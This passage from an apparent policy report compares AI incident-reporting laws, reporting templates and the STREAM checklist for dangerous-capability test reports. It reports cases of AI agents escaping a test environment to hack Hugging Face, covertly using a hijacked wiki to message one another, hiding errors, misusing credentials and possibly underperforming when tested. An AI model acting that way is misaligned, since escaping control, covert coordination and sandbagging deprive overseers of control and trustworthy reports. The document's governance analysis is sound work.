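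Privacy is a serious objection to sharing logs. An office agent's log may contain the emails of people who have never heard of the agent and haven't agreed to an investigation. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted extracts in the incident report and keeping the full log for investigators who ask for it. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores none of their data by default, so there may be no log to redact. Keeping logs longer for high-risk uses, such as agents that can spend money, would help investigators but would also mean storing more of the most sensitive data.

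Companies also treat system prompts and the code around their models as trade secrets, and details of a failed safeguard could help attackers before it is fixed. Investigators could examine this material in confidence, but regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it, and outsiders could not check the conclusions. The public has the same problem with crash reports when NHTSA withholds the software version.

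These objections are much weaker for some fields than for others. A version number, the access route and a list of the agent's permissions contain little private information, and competitors would learn little from them. Exact usage figures may be commercially sensitive, but a company could publish ranges instead, as the trauma template does for blood pressure, if the ranges are much narrower than the OECD's four. All of the objections are strongest for full logs.

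Liability may do more than any of this to deter companies from keeping incident records. Ezell and colleagues note that the law on incident data is unclear, which can discourage companies from documenting what went wrong. An injured customer could use a developer's thorough logs as evidence in court, but would not have that evidence against a competitor that deletes everything after a month.

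## Incident reports required by law in Europe, California and New York

A company that fears lawsuits has good reason to keep quiet about an AI incident, so some governments have made reporting compulsory. The reporting duties cover only severe events, and some have not yet taken effect. Several of the most widely discussed AI failures of 2026 did not clearly meet any of the legal definitions.

### Four duties to report

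| Law | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
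| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours (to an appropriate authority) if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment, education and biometric identification, and AI inside regulated products such as lifts. The provider, usually the developer, has to report. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

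- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after learning of it. It has ten days if someone died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement", an illegal act that harms people's collective interests in several countries. A provider that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report first.

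The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains these terms but leaves some vague. For example, the cost of property damage is "not decisive", yet it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale, but the guidance's examples of indirect harm include a single person who is refused a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. Providers might disagree about whether to report such a case.

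A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a high-risk system, must tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. Until the provider has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation, which can include updating software or editing log files. This rule preserves evidence for investigators but might delay an urgent repair.

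Many incidents don't have to be reported under Article 73 because other EU laws already cover them. Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the draft guidance applies the same limit to AI that manages electricity, water, gas or road traffic. AI components of cars and aircraft are entirely exempt. A count of AI failures based only on Article 73 reports would therefore miss most of those in medical devices, power supply and transport.

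Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them, so the Commission refers providers to a voluntary code of practice. The code sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Its deadlines of ten days for deaths and two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure are the same as those in Article 73.

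California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which has four parts:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
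4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth part of California's definition can apply before anyone has suffered harm. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition, though an earlier version of the act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements its law will matter well beyond the state. Illinois has since passed its own law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

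### Which duties apply in December 2026

The duty in Article 55 applies now, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

It is less clear when Article 73 applies. When the Commission opened its consultation on the draft guidance in September 2025, it expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. A week before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

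Article 73 is in a separate chapter of the Act, on monitoring products after their sale. In September, artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the text, *Article 73*, still listed August 2, 2026 as the article's start date. Even if that date has not moved, the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the postponement as covering the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems. Therefore, probably no provider owes an Article 73 report yet.

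Official totals will also take time, since SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish annual anonymised summaries only from 2027. In Europe, much of what outsiders know about Article 55 reports comes from Commission spokespeople and OpenAI.

### Three incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the EU rules required a report on this incident but may not require reports on future ones. One weakness is that Article 55's duties begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased internal research model.

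According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack. This is probably because nobody died or was hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, whose broader bill the governor had vetoed, told Pho that settling for the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

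In the second incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI still filed a report, which the Commission confirmed in September. A spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has named the provision that required it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to a clause in the code of practice under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The clause makes it less risky for a company to report a doubtful case.

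Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on a third event, the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026). Euractiv adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. Without a clear threshold, nobody can list the events that companies should have reported, so nobody can measure case completeness. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

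The wiki case also shows the limits of relying on providers, because outside researchers discovered it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. US aviation collects reports from many sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, with at least ten smaller systems supplementing the main one. SB 53 goes some way towards collecting reports from many sources by letting members of the public report to the state as well.

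### The Commission's two templates

The European Commission has written a template for each of the two reporting duties. Its template for Article 73, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is a draft with five parts, the last of which is a box for general comments.

| Subject | Fixed answers or short entries | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Authority, reference number, type of report, kind of harm, and dates of the incident, its detection, this report and the next one | None |
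| People | Contact details of the provider, its representative, the submitter and whoever first reported the incident | Reports already made under other laws |
| System | EU database number, name, model, catalogue, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | Description and intended purpose |
| Incident | Number of users affected, and whether the operator was a professional | What went wrong, its effects, the likely cause and remedial action |
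| Provider's analysis | Whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment, and whether the assessment is still adequate | Preliminary findings, first actions, planned investigations, root cause, or reasons why the incident is not reportable |

The form has 47 boxes for names and contact details and nine for the AI system, though few reporters would need all 47. Batch numbers and a reference to the "manufacturer" suggest that its drafters adapted a form for physical products, perhaps medical devices. As a result, "model" is ambiguous. The provider of a scheduling program built on another company's language model could enter the name of the program or of the language model.

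The form's box for the "date and time" of detection also specifies a format with no time. Another box is for the date on which the manufacturer became aware of "reportability", but the legal time limit starts when the provider learns of the serious incident. Suppose a company hears of a death on March 1, its lawyers decide on March 9 that it is reportable, and it files on March 15. The report is four days late, but on the form it would appear to have taken only six days.

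The eight boxes for kinds of harm leave out the words "serious" and "irreversible", and the last one, "all other reportable incidents", matches nothing in the legal definition. The scale of the harm is measured only by the number of users affected. If a recruiter's software wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants, the report could list only one affected user, because the recruiter is the user.

Almost everything an investigator would want to know about the cause goes into free text. The form has no separate field for the system's settings, its permissions, its safeguards, how the problem was discovered or how often people used the system. It does have a field for the software version, which many voluntary forms lack.

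The Commission published the template for general-purpose models on November 4, 2025. Its fields follow the information that the code of practice requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The code's list covers these matters:

- start and end dates, or the best approximation
- the harm and the people it affected
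- the chain of events
- the model, and the evidence that it was involved
- what the provider has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that authorities do
- the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed
- related patterns found in monitoring, including near misses

This is closer to what an investigation needs than the high-risk form is. But apart from the dates and the model's name, nearly every item requires a written answer, which makes reports hard to count or compare unless someone categorizes the answers later.

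California's SB 53 prescribes less. Its reporting channel must cover four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The last item is useful because it would separate failures inside a laboratory from failures among customers, and the Commission's high-risk form lacks it. The law does not list the model's version, the number of people affected or the cause, so a developer could leave all three out of the description.

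### How three frameworks treat the same facts

Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with the OECD's list and the components that CSET proposed for compulsory reports. All three cover dates, but the Commission separates the incident's start and end dates from the date it was detected. The Commission does not define the start or end date in its form, or specify whether a month is enough when the day is unknown. The frameworks differ more on the other subjects.

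| Subject | Commission, high-risk form | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The exact product, by database number, serial or batch number and version | How people used the system, its autonomy, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets |
| Causes | Open questions at first, with the root cause in the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, plus categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
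| Impact | Number of users | Affected groups, such as children, businesses or trade unions | Severity, plus whether the harm is remediable, how often it occurs and whether people could opt out |

These choices suit different readers. A market surveillance authority can question the provider, so it first needs to identify the product, while a researcher who downloads a database has no one to question and needs categories to count. But categories chosen early can be wrong. A reporter who ticks "human error" on the second day may be repeating the first explanation a manager offered. Sidhu and colleagues see the opposite problem with the Commission's open questions, which may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

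Their own template is meant to avoid both problems by letting reporters add information over time. The first report covers what the reporter can reasonably know, and detailed technical analysis can come later. The authority assigns an ID to the initial report, and the reporter repeats it on each follow-up and on the final report. Without this shared ID, a database could count one incident three times, as can happen with crash reports.

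Reporters mark dates, the numbers of users and other people affected, and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown, which would let an analyst leave the estimates out of a calculation. The description of the event must cover only what the system observably did. Reporters describe suspected causes in a separate part, where they also assign them to categories such as data, the model, user behaviour and gaps in governance.

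The template's design is inconsistent in places. It requires the model's name and version and doesn't accept "unknown", so a customer who doesn't know the version would have to guess, as early users of FLARE-AI did. It also requires the reporter's name, which rules out anonymous reports. It has room for permissions and safeguards but no field for activity logs, the means of detection or the number of uses. Sidhu and colleagues offer it as a starting point and report no trial of it.

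### A hospital loses its appointments for six hours

Suppose a clerk at a hospital in Germany asks an AI agent to remove duplicate bookings. At 9:00 on March 3, the agent deletes all the appointment records. Forty clerks work on paper until technicians restore the records from a backup at 15:00. The hospital postpones about 900 appointments, but nobody is injured. The agent runs on a frontier model that both American laws cover, and all four duties are in force.

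| Rule | Is a report due? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Almost certainly not | Routine scheduling is probably not a high-risk use. Even if it were, the disruption was reversible and nobody's health suffered |
| Article 55 | No | The event caused none of the serious harms, though the model's provider could report it voluntarily |
| SB 53 | No | It involved no death, injury or catastrophe, and the model did not deceive its developer |
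| RAISE Act | No | The definition is the same as California's |

The hospital may still have to report the event as a cybersecurity incident. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in critical sectors to report any event that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to their services, even if the disruption is temporary. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Germany's authorities could therefore have a full account of the deletion in their cybersecurity files but none in their AI files. The OECD's definition would also include the event if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, because an ordinary incident under that definition need not be serious or irreversible.

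Small changes to the story would change the answer under Article 73, assuming the agent counts as high-risk and no other EU law takes precedence. If the backup had failed, the hospital would have lost its records for good. The draft guidance lists the loss of patient data that nobody can reliably restore as an example of irreversible disruption, so the provider would have two days to report. If technicians were still trying to restore the records on the second day, the provider would send an initial report. If they then succeeded, it could close the case with the form's option for a final report on a non-reportable incident. The limit would be 15 days if a postponed appointment had put a patient in hospital, and ten days if the patient had died.

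The agent makes the same mistake in every version, but whether an AI regulator hears about it depends on the hospital's backup and on which patients had appointments that day.

If someone did report the original event, the forms would record different facts about it.

| Fact | Commission, high-risk form | California's four items | Template by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outage lasted six hours | Free text, since start and end are the same date | Free text | Start and end, if the reporter adds the hours |
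| It affected 40 clerks | Number of users | Free text | Number of users, known |
| It affected about 900 patients | Free text | Free text | Number of non-users, estimated |
| The agent had permission to delete records | Free text | Free text | Deployment configuration, in free text |
| Version | Software version | Free text | Model version |
| Type of harm | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Reasons the event qualifies, though it doesn't | "Other", since no category covers disrupted services |

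"Free text" in the table means only that the reporter could mention the fact. A reporter in a hurry might write that the agent "temporarily removed scheduling data", which is true but leaves out almost everything in the table.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

The argument for reporting near misses is that, as in the hospital example, the same error can end in a postponed check-up or a death, so a regulator that waits for a death misses most of the warnings. Suppose agents wrongly delete hospital records 200 times a year and the backup fails once. A regulator that hears only about serious incidents gets one report, and can't tell from it whether the hospital was careless or the agent has a common fault. With all 200 reports, it might notice that 150 involved the same model version.

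Other high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They cite CSET researchers who support mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. A related argument is that harms too small to matter individually can be severe in total.

The Commission's draft guidance makes the opposite case, that restricting the duty to serious incidents filters out information that requires no action from authorities. According to The Next Web, the EU unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models had 36 people in August 2026. If 20 companies each reported ten near misses a day, each member of that unit would have about 2,000 reports a year to read.

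"Near miss" is also hard to define. An agent that asks permission to delete a database and is refused has arguably come close to causing harm, but it has also behaved as it should. A company that reported every such request would look far more dangerous than one that reported none, much as cautious companies did in California's disengagement reports.

Current rules make some use of near misses. SB 53's clause on deceptive models can require a report before any harm occurs. Hennis points out that under the EU code of practice, near misses can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. But the company does not have to send the AI Office a separate report on each near miss.

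It would be better to require monthly counts of a few events that software can recognise without human judgment than to impose a general duty to report near misses, which would probably produce many reports that could not be compared. California now requires such counts for hard braking by automated vehicles. For AI agents, one such event might be any deletion from a live database that someone reverses within 24 hours. The company would also report how many tasks gave an agent permission to delete, so that regulators could calculate a rate and ask for full reports only when it rose.

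### Confidential or public reports

Companies will probably write more frankly about unfixed weaknesses and private data if their reports stay confidential. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that learning from failures and punishing them tend to require opposite designs, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Systems that pursue both aims are rare, and the paper suggests that each aim may need its own system. The European Commission does both, since its AI Office receives the reports and the Commission can fine the companies that send them. The code's clause that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing only partly solves this problem.

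Confidentiality also protects the regulator and the company from scrutiny. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company commented publicly, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web. The Commission would not give the date of OpenAI's report, so outsiders can't judge whether it arrived "without undue delay". The secrecy also keeps other companies that run similar agents from learning from the report.

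Companies can publish incidents themselves. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes six cases from training and evaluation in which unreleased OpenAI models misbehaved, for example by hiding errors or misusing credentials. OpenAI's disclosure went beyond what any of the four laws would clearly have required. But when companies choose which cases to publish, a company that discloses six has not necessarily had more failures than a competitor that discloses none.

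SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law but requires an anonymised yearly summary. There are so few frontier developers that the summary may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous. If it mentioned a model that had deceived its developer's monitors, journalists would have only a handful of companies to consider.

It would be more useful for a regulator to decide field by field what to publish, as NHTSA does with crash reports. It could promptly publish the dates, the kind of harm, the number of people affected and the model version, and withhold logs and attack details until the developer has fixed the fault. Companies would probably ask to withhold the model version too, as they can in crash reports, but the regulator would do well to refuse.

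## STREAM, a checklist for reporting dangerous-capability tests

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of what developers should include when they describe their own tests in a model report. Incident reports cover failures that have already happened, so anyone who wants to know before a model's release whether it could help someone misuse chemistry or biology has to rely mostly on these descriptions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the first version in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and cited CONSORT, the clinical trial checklist, as a precedent.

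This version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It would need further criteria to cover red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run them.

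### How the team wrote it

Luca Righetti, one of the team, wrote a checklist in 2024 for analysing reports of such tests. The three lead authors each extended it separately, looking for details that model reports often left out, and then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after hearing from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They chose these experts for their experience with transparency standards, the design of these tests or misuse research. Five people used a near-final version to score two model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

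Unlike the cardiac arrest group, the STREAM team held no formal votes. The standard therefore reflects the judgment of its eight authors after taking advice, and nobody has published how far the 23 experts agreed with it. Four of the authors worked for METR and SecureBio, which test AI models.

McCaslin and colleagues wanted criteria that developers could not satisfy with empty phrases, that took little extra work, that exposed nothing sensitive, and that different reviewers would score alike. They replaced vague questions, such as how the developer created the test, with concrete ones, such as whether someone independent had checked the answer key. When they wrote sample answers, many criteria needed only a few sentences. They also supply a three-page template of unfinished sentences with blanks for details such as the number of questions. This may avoid a weakness of CONSORT's form, where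 an author can cite a page that doesn't contain the required information.

### Six categories and two levels of credit

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further details needed for full credit. The table gives one example from each category.

| Category | Criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability the test measures, and who might misuse it | Why the test is a good measure, and its main limits |
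| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered | If the developer used only part of a test, its full length and how the developer chose the part |
| Elicitation | 3 | A list of methods, including prompts, tools and how the developer sampled answers | Detailed descriptions, with resource limits and model settings |
| Model performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval | How many times the developer ran the test |
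| Baseline performance | 5 | The number and qualifications of the people who took the test for comparison | How the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer put this on record beforehand |

On each criterion, a model report gets half a point for meeting the whole minimum, and a full point if it also has all or most of the further details. Those details can't make up for an incomplete minimum, so a report that says a test was run ten times but gives no confidence interval gets no points for that criterion.

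Reviewers count only what is in the model report. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives experts' scores but the model report doesn't repeat them, the report doesn't meet the criterion. This rule saves readers from searching for the information, but a low score doesn't prove the information is secret.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a model report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. A total score could hide a serious gap. For example, a report might score 22 out of 23 but still be hard to interpret because it doesn't explain how the developer prompted the model.

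### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all worked on STREAM, carried out the first audit. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit shows what developers reported before they had the checklist to follow.

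For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. The Gemini report had only one initial scorer because time was short. The team sent its judgments to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising them.

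The paper doesn't report how often the two scorers agreed, though STREAM itself requires that figure when people grade a model's answers. Without it, readers can't tell whether the team met its goal of minimising subjective judgment. Reed and colleagues concede that some subjectivity was unavoidable and that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores.

They give the number of criteria as 28 when describing their method but as 23 in their results. Some of the 28 are alternatives, so they can't all apply to one test:

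- three apply only if people grade the answers
- three apply only if an AI model grades them
- three apply only if the developer compares the model with people
- two apply only if it doesn't

An open-ended test with one kind of grader and a human comparison therefore has 23 applicable criteria (28 − 3 − 2). A multiple-choice test needs no graders, so it has 20 with a human comparison and 19 without one. Reed and colleagues don't explain their total of 23, but it is probably the number of criteria that can apply to a single test. The number of experts consulted is also 23, by coincidence.

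Eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were partly satisfied. A report combining the best practice from all three would therefore meet at least the minimum on 16 criteria, or 70%. OpenAI's actual report met the minimum on only 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, and on 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The best-described test in Anthropic's report met it on 11 of 23, and the best-described test in Google's on 5 of 19.

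Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Google gave confidence intervals for its results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

Google's charts compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, as the researchers acknowledge in a caption, so that comparison favors Gemini.

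None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues discuss three of them:

- **An example question and answer.** Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether it tested the recall of facts or the ability to plan.
- **Full details of elicitation.** If a model scores badly, readers need these details to judge whether it lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. Results for public benchmarks often lack such settings too.
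- **What would have falsified the conclusion.** Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't spell out what combination of results would have led it to a different overall judgment of risk.

### The virology test

VCT tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one answer from a list, but SecureBio recommends a format in which the model has to identify every correct answer.

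| Format | o1, the older model | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, in OpenAI's report | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers, in SecureBio's later tests | 35% | 44% |

Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought o3 was no better at this than o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it.

The harder format can separate models because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose each question has five statements to judge as right or wrong. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly, with independent errors, will get all five right about 35% of the time (0.81⁵). At 85%, it will do so about 44% of the time. These accuracies are hypothetical.

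They are invented to match SecureBio's two scores, and they show how a four-point gap in judging statements can become a nine-point gap on the test.

Criterion 2.ii, on answer format and scoring, is the field that would have warned readers not to take the tie at face value. At minimum, a developer must state the format, which OpenAI did. For full credit, it must also point out and justify any departure from the method that the test's designers recommend, in this case a harder format. OpenAI could hardly have done so, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. Even with that disclosure, only a second run in the harder format could have shown that o3 had improved.

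The format may not explain the whole difference between the two rows. OpenAI used an early version of VCT with slightly different questions, and SecureBio may have used other prompts or settings.

Comparisons with people also depend on the format. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that experts score about 22% when they have to find all the correct answers, and frontier models about 52%. In that format, o3 scores 44%, twice the experts' score. Comparing the experts' 22% with o3's 59% from a different format would make the model look almost three times as good as them.

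### After the first audit

Reed and colleagues recommended more audits of this kind, but nobody seems to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 model report, so it is hard to say whether the gaps they found still exist. They had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time.

Some 2026 reports cover items on the checklist. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a model against Meta's risk framework, combines repeated runs of each chemical and biological test and notes that scores varied somewhat with the system prompt. It also includes versions of some tests in which the model had tools, and warns that good tools can hide differences between models. Developers may include such details for reasons unrelated to STREAM, so better reports would not prove that the checklist had worked.

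There is little public evidence of how many developers use the template. The audit may have had more influence than the template, because it gave each company a list of specific gaps, much like the requests that improved medical papers.

McCaslin and colleagues thought STREAM would be relatively easy to extend to other risks, such as cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves, but no such version seems to have appeared. Government institutes have started to write more general guidance, such as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from NAAIMES, an international network. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists how flexible report templates should be among the open questions from one discussion, because evaluations vary so widely.

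### Reasons for secrecy

Some information on the STREAM checklist, such as the methods that produced a model's best performance, could help attackers. Other details are commercially valuable. Once test questions are public, developers may train future models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make those models' scores unreliable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has proposed rules for what to publish. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who should see it.

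| Tier | Who sees it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those responsible for the model's safety, such as its developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

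The Forum wants developers to publish an example question with any hazardous parts redacted, so by that standard secrecy is a poor reason to omit one. Developers have a stronger case for withholding elicitation details, because the Forum found no consensus on publishing them, although many experts thought they should be public too. The Forum suggests that developers could at least publish general information, such as the hours they spent on elicitation.

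The tiers don't specifically mention the conditions that would falsify a conclusion. A pass mark would seem to give an attacker little help. Reed and colleagues suggest another obstacle, that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together and can't easily specify in advance how they will do so. They propose publishing a non-binding, indicative list of results that would raise the risk level.

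How much a developer should disclose can also depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to misuse. A developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold might publish only the overall level of risk, which makes sense for security but leaves the public with the least information about the most dangerous models.

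According to UK AISI, Canada's AI Safety Institute has argued for maximum transparency, with similar exceptions for hazardous test material and insights into how to get around a model's safeguards.

### Vouching for what readers can't see

STREAM lets a developer omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if it shares the detail with an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party vouches for it in the model report. For example, an institute could confirm that the elicitation followed good practice without revealing the prompts.

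Readers then have to trust the independent party. AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluators, is meant to give them a reason to do so. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the research organisation Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* web page dates the standard to December 4, 2025.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training and discloses which versions it received. It also discloses its funding and refuses payment that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can mark confidential business information for redaction, but they can't use redactions to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

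Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's checks on conflicts of interest have serious gaps. Evaluators report whether their staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, which leaves out people who have just left the company or hope to join it. According to Bak-Coleman, METR answered "No" in an assessment of Anthropic although one evaluator was discussing a job there. The answer was correct because the question covers only current employment. The question is precise but too narrow, and covering a longer period would partly fix it. *PNAS*, for instance, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

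Independence is also of little use without access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report.

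Goyal and colleagues also simulated audits, using small neural networks as the auditors. Whether the auditors could detect that a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input depended on their access to the model's internal workings. That access mattered less when they measured whether a model treated two groups differently, and more data and computing power helped more. Anyone who vouches for a test should therefore state what access they had and which questions they could investigate.

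Evaluators and companies also disagree about who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both companies had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. Another source said that what companies consider trade secrets can overlap with information about a model's risk. A rule that allows redacting trade secrets but not unfavorable findings is hard to apply when the same sentence contains both. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, access and terms of work.

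The field is also small. SecureBio designed the virology test, employs two of STREAM's authors, helped write AEF-1 and assesses models before release, sometimes with developers covering its costs. It discloses its funding. Such overlap is natural when few people have the expertise, but it leaves few outside organisations that could check the work.

### Full marks for a weak test

McCaslin and colleagues state that a model report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests are badly flawed. On several criteria, a developer can get full credit by explaining why it didn't do something. A brief explanation is enough if the developer used an AI model to grade answers without checking the grades, or didn't try alternative testing conditions. If it didn't compare the model with people, it can get full credit by justifying the omission and offering another reference point.

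This is reasonable for a reporting standard, because a reader who learns that nobody checked the grader can discount the result. But someone who sees only the STREAM score would miss the problem and might take full marks as evidence that the model is safe.

A developer can also report a test completely without knowing that something went wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested and underperform, and suggests that this could explain a dip in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6's results in an uplift trial. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers whether the developer looked for signs of this. A new field could record how the developer checked and how often it found such signs, with "did not check" as a separate answer from "found none".

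## Shared data formats for AI evaluation results

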